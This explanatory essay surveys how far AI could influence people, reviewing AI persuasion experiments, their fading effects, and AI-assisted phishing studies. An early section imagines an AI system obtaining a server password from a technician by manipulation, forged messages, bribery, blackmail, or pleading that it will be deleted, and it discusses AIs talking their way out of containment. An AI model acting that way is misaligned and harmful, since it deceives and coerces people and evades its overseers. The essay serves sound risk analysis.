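# How far AI could steer people through persuasion, deception, payment, threats and attachment

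## Kinds of influence and degrees of control

AI systems influence people when their words, images or offers change what those people believe, want or do. This influence matters to researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, because an AI system without a body can act on much of the physical world only through people. It might convince them, trick them, pay them, threaten them or win their affection. People have long used these methods on one another, and experimenters now measure how well AI systems do at one of them, persuasion in conversation.

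Opinions differ widely on how far such influence could go. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, put the sceptical view in a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit. He said that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." His host, who worries about AI far more than Caplan does, agreed on this point.

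Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), holds the opposing view. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he gives the standard reply to people who would keep such an AI isolated inside a computer: "Humans are not secure systems", so the AI will persuade someone to let it out. One of those people objected, much as Caplan might, that he could hardly imagine any words that would make him break a firm resolution. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the comparison with software further, treating people who have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence as proof that existing AI can already "hack" humans. It also reports a friend's objection that a society, unlike an operating system, isn't fine one minute and hacked the next, because people notice strange happenings, adapt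 and push back.

Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from the two sides talking about different things. Caplan was talking about whether ten words could drive one man to the most extreme act there is. In the same interview he said that a psychologically normal person can hardly listen to a very biased news source for long without picking up its views, so he plainly believes that words can move ordinary people over time. The LessWrong essay concedes that the people whom chatbots have harmed so far are probably more mentally ill than average. The two sides also differ over which methods count. Some people who dismiss "superpersuasion" picture only talk, while many who fear it include blackmail, bribery and lies.

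### Seven ways to get a password

Suppose that an AI system wants the administrator password for a company's servers, and that a technician on the night shift knows it.

*Persuasion* changes what someone believes, wants or does by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. The system could tell the technician that a backup will fail at four in the morning, attach the logs and ask for the password to fix the fault. She can read the logs, ring a colleague and say no. *Manipulation* bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting a bias, an emotion or a need. In this case the fault is still real, but the system waits until the end of a double shift, sets a needless five-minute countdown and reminds her how her manager reacted to the last outage. *Deception* causes someone to hold a false belief so that they act on it. The system could invent the fault and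 forge the signature of the head of security on its message.

*Inducement* means getting someone to act by offering something they want, such as money, status or help. The system offers her £5,000. She may know exactly who is asking and why, and think the act is a bad idea for the company, but still take the money. *Coercion* means getting someone to act by making refusal harmful to them, through a threat or control of their circumstances. The system has read her private messages and will send them to her husband if she refuses, or it draws up the staff rota and can leave her without shifts.

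The last two kinds of influence depend on past interactions between the person and the system. *Attachment* is an emotional bond that makes a person act for the sake of the one they are bonded to. The technician has talked to the system every night for a year. When it tells her that the company will delete it in the morning, she hands over the password to save the system. *Deference* is adopting an adviser's judgement without checking it, because the adviser has usually been right. The system has diagnosed four hundred faults correctly, so when it asks for the password during the next diagnosis, she types it in without reading the explanation.

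These kinds of influence differ in what would end them. The deception ends if she visits the server room. The inducement fails if she doubts that the money will come. The countdown probably stops working after a night's sleep. The threat lasts longer, but it gives her a strong reason to look for a way out. A good counter-argument may do nothing against attachment, since no argument produced it. Real attempts often mix these kinds. A fraudster who poses as the boss, demands an answer within the hour and hints at dismissal is using deception, time pressure and a threat in one message.

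Definitions of persuasion differ, and conclusions differ with them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits persuasion to offering people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which he says works by deceiving them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, counts almost any directed social influence as persuasion, explicitly including deception, relationship-building and inventing new religions. A finding that AI is "more persuasive than people" is therefore a much larger claim under Linch's definition than under Simon's.

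One case resists sorting under any of these schemes. Suppose the system sends the technician a warning that describes three companies where a slow response to a fault destroyed customer data. All three stories are true and she can look them up. The system leaves out the far more numerous companies that lost data because an employee gave a password to a stranger. Judged by its sentences this is persuasion, and judged by the picture it leaves in her head it is deception. In his interview Caplan borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Huemer that has the same shape: a school teaches its pupils nothing all day except true, fact-checked stories of bad things done by Jews. No sentence is false, and the pupils come away with an overwhelmingly false view of Jews. (Caplan's own target is the news, which he thinks does this with plane crashes and terrorism.)

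The definition of deception given above requires a false belief but not a false statement, so it covers Huemer's school. But every advocate selects which facts to present. A barrister or a competitive debater leaves out the other side's best points, and nobody calls that fraud, partly because the audience expects it and an opponent will supply what is missing. A selective warning is best counted as deception when the missing facts would reverse its conclusion and the speaker omits them for that reason. That test depends on the speaker's purpose, which may be hard to establish for an AI system.

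### How far up the scale

The kinds of influence say nothing about its strength. One scale for that, drawn up by a writer inclined to agree with Caplan, has six levels:

1. Below human: the system can bring you round to a well-supported point, but a friend or a reasonably good salesman does better in general.
2. Ordinary human: it does about as well as someone in your life who badly wants something from you, or as the best salesman at the local car dealership.
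3. Charismatic leader: it can get people to devote themselves to a cause they would never otherwise have taken up, as Hitler or Rasputin did.
4. Charismatic leader at scale: it has the same pull on each person, but works on very many people at once, with an appeal fitted to each and all the effort directed at one goal.
5. Hypnotic: it can get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible.
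6. Arbitrary control, or puppeteering: it can make a chosen person do any chosen act, down to moving an arm one inch to the left.

The scale's creator thinks AI has already passed the lowest level, would be surprised if anything above the "charismatic leader at scale" level were possible, and would be very surprised by arbitrary control, mainly because a conversation may carry too little information into and out of a brain. This is one person's considered guess, not based on any experiment. The scale's creator is not sure that the middle levels are easy either. Much everyday persuasion is trade, and an AI by default has no money, status or company to trade with. Famous charmers also owed much to their circumstances. Rasputin's hold on the Russian court rested largely on the belief of the Tsar and Tsarina that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and people who were not under his influence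 murdered him.

The levels are not evenly spaced and do not all measure the same thing. Going from one charismatic leader to the same leader at scale increases the number of people influenced but not the power over each of them. The hypnotic level adds acts that the person would ordinarily refuse, and arbitrary control removes every limit on who can be controlled and what they can be made to do.

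Linch instead compares AI with human persuaders, using four levels: the median person, the median professional at the relevant task, the best person in the world, and superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the best person's. In October 2026, Linch guessed that AI systems were between the median person and the median professional. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted opinions further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, which might suggest a higher level. Linch accepts the result but calls the set-ups contrived, and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have accomplished outside the laboratory.

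Superhuman persuasion is far weaker than arbitrary control. An AI could outperform every human fundraiser even if most of the people it asked refused to give.

### Some person, this person, any person

Three claims about influence sound alike and need very different evidence:

- Some person will do this act.
- This particular person will do it.
- Any person will do any act.

A system with modest powers of persuasion can get *some* technician to give up a password if it approaches enough of them. If each technician has a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying, the system approaches 5,000 of them, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or a little over 99%. The chance that a technician named in advance complies is still one in a thousand. Approaching many people and working only with those who respond is called *target selection*,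 and most fraud by mass e-mail relies on it.

The arithmetic has two weak points. Decisions are not independent if the people who refuse also raise the alarm, which is the pushback the friend in the LessWrong essay had in mind. Target selection also requires many candidates. If only two people know the password, the system has little choice of target and is back to having to influence a particular person.

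Arguments on this subject often shift from one claim to another. *Slightly super persuasion will do* points to people in the grip of chatbot delusions, which is evidence that some people will do ruinous things under an AI's influence. It also suggests that an AI could win over the heads of AI companies, but that claim is about particular people and needs a separate argument. The argument it gives is that these leaders are heavily selected for expecting AI to turn out well, which is conjecture about their character with no measured case behind it. Caplan's remark denies that any intelligence could get one particular man to do one particular act in ten words. If he is right, no intelligence can make every person do whatever it wants, at least not that briefly. His remark leaves open whether an AI could find a willing technician.

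A claim about influence doesn't mean much unless it also specifies the size of the request, the time available, the channel and the speaker. Nearly anyone will tell a stranger the time, but very few will hand over their savings. Caplan allowed ten words, the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a chatbot that someone uses daily has years. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used only text, between strangers. A commenter on the LessWrong essay observes that words that work from a big, frightening man may not work from a small child or an AI.

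Persuasion can also wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their opinion experiments five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. An AI trying to build a loyal following would fail if its influence faded this much, unless it kept up the conversation. Fading would not protect the company with the servers, because the AI would have to persuade someone only once to get a password.

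### What the numbers measure

Most experiments on AI persuasion report a *percentage-point effect* (pp), the average shift on a 0 to 100 agreement scale compared with a control group. In the opinion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three such scales, which the researchers averaged, before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, because people's answers drift a little between ratings even when nobody has argued with them. Across the first two studies, the AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than the control conversation did.

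To illustrate the size of the effect, Simon uses the average of about ten points from an earlier British study with more than 42,000 participants. He compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

That picture assumes that everybody moves by about the average, which an average cannot show. Take 100 people who all start at 20, firmly against a proposal. Each of these outcomes is a mean shift of 14 points:

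| What happens | People who end up above 50 |
|---|---|
| All 100 rise by 14 points, to 34 | 0 |
| 20 people rise by 70 points, to 90; the other 80 stay put | 20 |
| 30 people rise by 60 points, to 80; 40 fall by 10, to 10; the other 30 stay put | 30 |

In the top row, the persuader has moved everyone slightly but converted nobody. In the middle row, the persuader has gained twenty enthusiasts, a result that someone looking for recruits would much prefer. In the bottom row, some people have also moved away from the persuader's position, which the average does not show.

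Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. This gives some evidence of how far individuals moved, but a person who starts at 45 changes sides by moving six points, while a person who starts at 10 must move more than forty. The 48% could therefore reflect a small shift in nearly everyone or a large shift in some.

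When the aim is to get people to act rather than to change their opinions, the natural measure is the *compliance rate*, the share of people approached who do what is asked. It is easy to confuse with other measures given in percentages. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised 14.7 "percentage points" more, which here means 14.7 pence more per person. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

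A compliance rate also depends heavily on which people are counted. Everyone in that experiment had signed up for a paid study and agreed to chat. If a system writes to 1,000 strangers, 20 reply and 10 of those do as it asks, its success rate is 50% among those who replied and 1% among those it wrote to.

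## Argument and information: what conversation with an AI changes

In most experiments on AI influence, the AI system can use only typed words. It can't pay or threaten the other person, the two have never met, and the conversation usually ends within 15 minutes. This nearly isolates persuasion from the other kinds of influence, although researchers rarely prevent the AI from making false claims.

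### AI against paid and practised people

In earlier contests between human and AI persuaders, the humans often had little reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to address this in four experiments, which they ran between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their analysis plans before collecting any data. Three experiments measured opinions and the fourth measured donations to charity.

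For the opinion experiments, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, without saying which, and the pair exchanged two to ten rounds of messages about a British policy proposal. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to persuade by providing information, because that instruction had worked best in earlier research.

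The human persuaders differed widely in pay and preparation. The table gives shifts relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 crowd workers selected by tournament | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation for results; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
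| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation for results; prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour; about £10 per conversation for results; prizes up to £1,000 | 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

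The tournament began with 1,154 crowd workers and kept roughly the best tenth. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, picking those they expected to argue best. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

No individual clearly beat the AI systems either. The best human persuader, a coached debater, moved people an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9. Estimates for one person are noisy, so the researchers pulled each one towards the average for that person's group. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

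The canvassers earned by far the most per hour but did no better than the crowd workers from the tournament. They are presumably skilled at talking to people on doorsteps and in the street, but here they had to type. The software also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or drafting a reply while they waited for the participant to respond. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited, and that speech might suit human persuaders better than text.

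### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the AI's lead, because a persuader who writes more and faster can fit more factual claims into a conversation.

First, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour training sessions to make them more persuasive. They practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

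The researchers then handicapped the AI by delaying its replies by about 92 seconds and asking it to write about as much as a debater. AI models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. They requested (E − pM) / (1 − p) words per message, where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. For example, if E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 words with 40% of the sample collected, the formula gives 44 words, which would bring the final average back to 51 if the AI complied.

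Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower (out of 100) for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by roughly half as much, but participants found the slowed AI more like a human. This suggests that the slowed AI lost its advantage mainly because it conveyed less information, and that any loss of warmth played a smaller part.

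Finally, an automated fact-checker found about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, or 75% when counting only accurate claims. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

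The slowed-AI experiment is strong evidence that AI's lead comes from writing more, and faster. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims explains the lead, because the researchers did not randomly assign that number. They changed the length of the replies and the delay before them together, and the number of claims fell as a result. The debaters' results also fit the theory imperfectly. The researchers report that 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. Yet they matched a slowed AI that made twelve. Human persuaders may persuade more with each claim, or have some other strength that makes up for the difference.

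Even if the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A long list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing most of them.

### Does information always help?

The idea that claims drive persuasion came from a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Models told to supply facts moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive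 as they could. Models told to appeal to moral values moved people less than either group.

Giving the models information about a participant's views or background so they could tailor their arguments increased the effect by less than half a point on average, and by no more than one point under any method. Training or instructing a model to persuade could increase it much more, but the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

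In the 2025 data, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the slowed one, which at that rate should have made it 7.5 points more persuasive, but the actual gap was 4.2 points. The most likely explanation is that each additional claim adds less as the number of claims grows.

Results on American issues were less clear-cut. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total, about the minimum wage and about college fees for illegal immigrants. They compared a plain instruction to persuade with the instruction to supply information, which they copied verbatim from the British research. Their main measure was the share of people who ended up on the AI's side, so their figures aren't comparable with average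 shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

With all the models combined, the information instruction made no clear difference, but it made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5 won over an extra 20.4% of participants with the plain instruction and 11.0% with the information instruction, and the older GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with the information instruction, but the differences were within the margin of error.

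Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Heavy use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. Urging the person to do something concrete, such as phoning a politician, best predicted a change of opinion. But the AI may have suggested such actions because the person was already starting to agree.

These findings don't directly contradict the British ones, because rating how prominently an AI uses evidence is different from counting its claims, and a model told to supply evidence may do it badly. But they make it hard to believe that adding facts will make every AI more persuasive. The best-supported conclusion is that in text conversations about policy, AI is more persuasive than people largely because it writes more and faster, and that for some models the useful part of the extra text is probably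 factual claims.

### Adverts, voters and quiz questions

Chen and colleagues also compared AI with the tools that political campaigns already use. On immigration, a conversation with an AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign-style video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for the AI models and an adjusted 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers took the video's figure from an earlier study. In both cases, the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the AI typically wrote more than 600 words in a conversation. A campaign deciding how to spend its money would also want to know how many voters would finish each.

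A 2025 *Nature* study of voters by Lin and colleagues has a similar weakness. According to Chen and colleagues, it tested 12 models on voters during elections in three countries, but compared them with human adverts only indirectly, using results from older experiments with other participants. The study also tested the role of information by forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence, and Lin and colleagues concluded that information makes AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reply that such a ban might make a model argue worse in general, so a weaker result would not prove that the missing facts caused it.

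All of these experiments depend on people reporting their own opinions. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions with right and wrong answers instead. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

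Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. These rates include people who would have given that answer anyway, so the change in accuracy is more informative. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell 15.1 points to 55.1%, and when a human did, it fell to 62.4%. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human.

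Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, almost entirely on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, instead of 72.6%, after they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders showed no comparable drop. Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but it suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI that they catch misleading them, though this is easier to catch with trivia than with policy.

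Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won partly by sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". But in the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so sounding certain can't be the general explanation.

AI has not always been more persuasive than people. When Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, it did no better overall than the human persuaders from the original experiment, though it did better at arguing for wrong answers. Linch cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which Hölbling and colleagues pooled the results of seven studies and found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Seven studies are too few to establish that the two were equal, and they tested older models than the 2026 contest did. Persuasiveness also depends on format. In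 the 2025 British experiments, an AI that could converse was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. The rough parity found in older studies is therefore compatible with AI's clear lead in 2026.

### From opinions to acts

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

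Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as AI being more than three times as effective. The evidence that the AI was more effective is much stronger than the evidence for the size of its lead. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead over the canvassers has also changed between versions of the paper, from 10.8 pence in the original, as summarised by Clark in the newsletter *Import AI 462*, to 14.7 pence in the current one.

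Linch objects that the stakes were a fraction of a pound, so the result may be weak evidence about real decisions to donate. By comparison, AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, who gave about £36 each of their own money. Participants in the experiment only had to give back part of a bonus they had just received, which is much easier. The experiment does show that an AI can change what people do as well as what they say, which the opinion experiments could not show.

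In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuader who changes opinions more also produces more action. They used 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. A conversation with an AI that urged participants to sign increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

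The versions of the AI that most improved people's opinion of a petition differed from those that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for gaining signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the strategies gained the most signatures, at 23.7 points, and having it help people plan when and how they would sign gained 21.2.

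Opinions and acts may still be related despite the near-zero correlation. With only 15 combinations, a rough calculation shows that the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. All eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to correlate with opinions. And because the comparison is between versions of the AI, it doesn't show that individuals sign petitions regardless of what they think of them.

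Another result helps to explain the mismatch. In these petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, which political scientists call persuasion, but gained signatures mostly among those who already did, which they call mobilisation. When AI seems to get people to act, it may often be prompting sympathisers to do something they already favoured. This limits what follows from the finding about claims. Presenting many facts may help an AI win over an opponent on a policy question but do little to make a supporter act, so opinion experiments are a poor guide to which AI systems, or which instructions to them, would best get people to act.

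### What is left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people, roughly two-thirds of the total, rated the same proposals again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and given the margin of error, the AI's remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

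The effect on donations did not detectably last. About four and a half months after the first conversation, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The researchers found no evidence that those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser gave more than those who had chatted about something neutral.

Earlier studies found that more of the effect remained, but they followed up sooner after the conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If an effect lost 60% of its remaining strength every month, practically nothing would be left after ten. The 14% that remained in the 2026 study suggests that the fading slows down and a small part of the effect lasts, although the two studies used different models and participants.

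The best-known claim of lasting change comes from a 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories. As Linch recounts it, belief fell by 20% and the reduction was still there two months later. The study had no human persuaders for comparison. Its results may differ from the 2026 results because of timing, since nobody knows what the believers thought after ten months. The subject may also matter, because someone who drops a belief about the moon landings over a specific piece of evidence can remember that evidence, while someone who changes their mind about government policy hears fresh news and other people's opinions every week that could change it again.

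The fading bears on whether the original shifts were real. Participants in such studies sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect which lasts for months is hard to explain that way. Their argument is persuasive for the part of the shift that lasted, but it applies less to the 86% that faded. Some of that was probably real change that wore off, and some may have been participants trying to please the researchers.

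### What the participants were not asked to do

None of these experiments asked participants to give up more than a bonus of a few pounds, some payment for a correct quiz answer, or the privacy of an email address. The quiz comes closest to testing whether people would act against their own interest, since those who followed bad advice lost money, but they did not know they were losing it. No one had to decide whether to do something they could see would harm them. Ethical rules restrict what researchers can try, and Linch reports that people in the field think such restrictions may cause experiments to understate what AI can do.

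The persuaders were strangers, and most of the conversations were brief. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's lead over strangers might not extend to a friend or doctor the listener trusts. They also leave open whether regular conversations would sustain or even strengthen the effect. The quiz is slight evidence that an AI's influence can weaken with repetition, but ten questions in a single sitting are too few to show what a year of daily use would do.

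Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to talk. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is why AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over into the world. AIs can win debates, but "they can't make you listen". 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports second-hand that only 73 of 8,000 people, fewer than one in a hundred, were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The main obstacle seems to be getting people to start a conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, participants could leave with their fee after two rounds of messages, but on average they stayed for seven.

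## Deception: getting people to act on a false picture

A fraudster has less trouble getting people to listen than a political campaigner does. Most people can ignore an invitation to discuss politics, but an accounts clerk has to open invoices. The fraudster also needs to change only what the clerk believes about her situation, not her opinions or values, and this can be enough to get her to do things that no honest argument would persuade her to do.

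Suppose the clerk works for a building firm and pays about 400 invoices a month. She receives an invoice for £48,000 that appears to come from the firm's steel supplier, with a note saying the supplier has changed banks. The firm did order steel and the amount looks right, so she enters the new account details and pays. But a thief sent the invoice, and he now has the money. If he had openly asked her to send him £48,000 of her employer's money, he would have had to overcome her honesty and her fear of losing her job. Because she thought the firm owed the money, her honesty gave her a reason to pay it on time.

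The clerk saw this as an ordinary morning's work. An ordinary person who is deceived like this can do great harm without overcoming any scruples, and how much harm depends mostly on what their job lets them do. Caplan would presumably eat a meal that someone had secretly poisoned, even if he is right that no ten words could make him kill himself.

Deception can only get a person to do something they would willingly do in some situation, and they must believe they are in that situation. The clerk will pay a supplier, but it is hard to think of a story that would get her to burn down the warehouse.

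### What a fraud needs

Much of the research concerns *phishing*, in which the sender of a message poses as someone else to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or pay. Spear phishing is tailored to one person.

The false sender has to be someone the target has reason to trust. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and those with more credible senders and more personal detail seemed less suspicious (correlations with suspicion of −0.44 and −0.49). The request also has to fit the target's role so that it doesn't seem odd. For example, a note about new bank details would seem normal to an accounts clerk but not to a receptionist.

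Finally, the fraud depends on the target not checking through a second channel, meaning a way of reaching the supposed sender that the fraudster doesn't control. The clerk could have rung the supplier on the number in last year's contract. Urgency helps the fraudster mainly by discouraging that call. Callers who pose as police officers also use the fear of arrest to discourage checking.

### Losses and clicks

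The clerk's case is what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which criminals redirect a payment by posing as a boss or supplier or by taking over their email account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. There were more complaints about people posing as government officials (32,424), but the average reported loss was lower, at about $25,000.

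The report also has a new category for complaints that mention AI, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. The FBI thinks the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether software wrote an email. None of these figures gives a compliance rate, since nobody knows how many clerks received a false invoice and threw it away.

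Phishing experiments measure how often deception fails as well as how often it succeeds. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, mostly from universities, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a human helped the AI.

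Each group had only about 25 people, so the apparent tie between AI and human experts could easily hide a real gap of 20 points in either direction. The AI also had the advantage of tailoring each email to its recipient's projects and interests, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. When a search for an employee's email address turned up public information, an AI system read the first five results, wrote a short profile, chose a suitable false sender and composed an email. A senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same by hand for 100 randomly chosen people, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the email. Everyone else received a generic email.

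| Email | Clicked, all recipients | Clicked, recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the human expert | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | about 7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 4.1% | about 5% |

The rates in the table are shares of delivered emails, whereas the paper's 10.0% for AI-personalised emails is a share of emails sent. Among staff with public information, whom the researchers assigned to the different emails at random, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about one and a half to two. This estimate is less precise than the paper's, because only about 600 of these people were sent generic emails. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but most of their generic emails went to staff without public information, who clicked less and could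 not be sent personalised emails.

The human expert did more than twice as well as the AI. The comparison covered only one human writer and 99 delivered emails, and the AI system used freely available models that were small enough to run on the researchers' own computers and weaker than the best models of the time. The result still contrasts with the opinion experiments, where AI systems beat every group of human persuaders by writing more and faster. Phishing emails are short, which limits that advantage.

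AI's advantage in phishing is its low cost. The expert spent seven minutes on each email and got about two clicks an hour. The AI could send thousands of emails at about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. An attacker who needed to fool one particular person would still have done better to hire the expert, at least compared with using these models.

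More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Staff who had the most public information about them clicked on 6.3% of the emails, about half the rate of the other two groups. Czybik and colleagues found that the emails included slightly less of a profile when it was long, which may partly explain the lower rate. Better models might use the information more effectively.

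In the German study, the university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful and so lowered the rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which raised the rates. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, who were also forewarned because they knew they were in a study about emails. Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked at least once. The study had no human-written emails for comparison.

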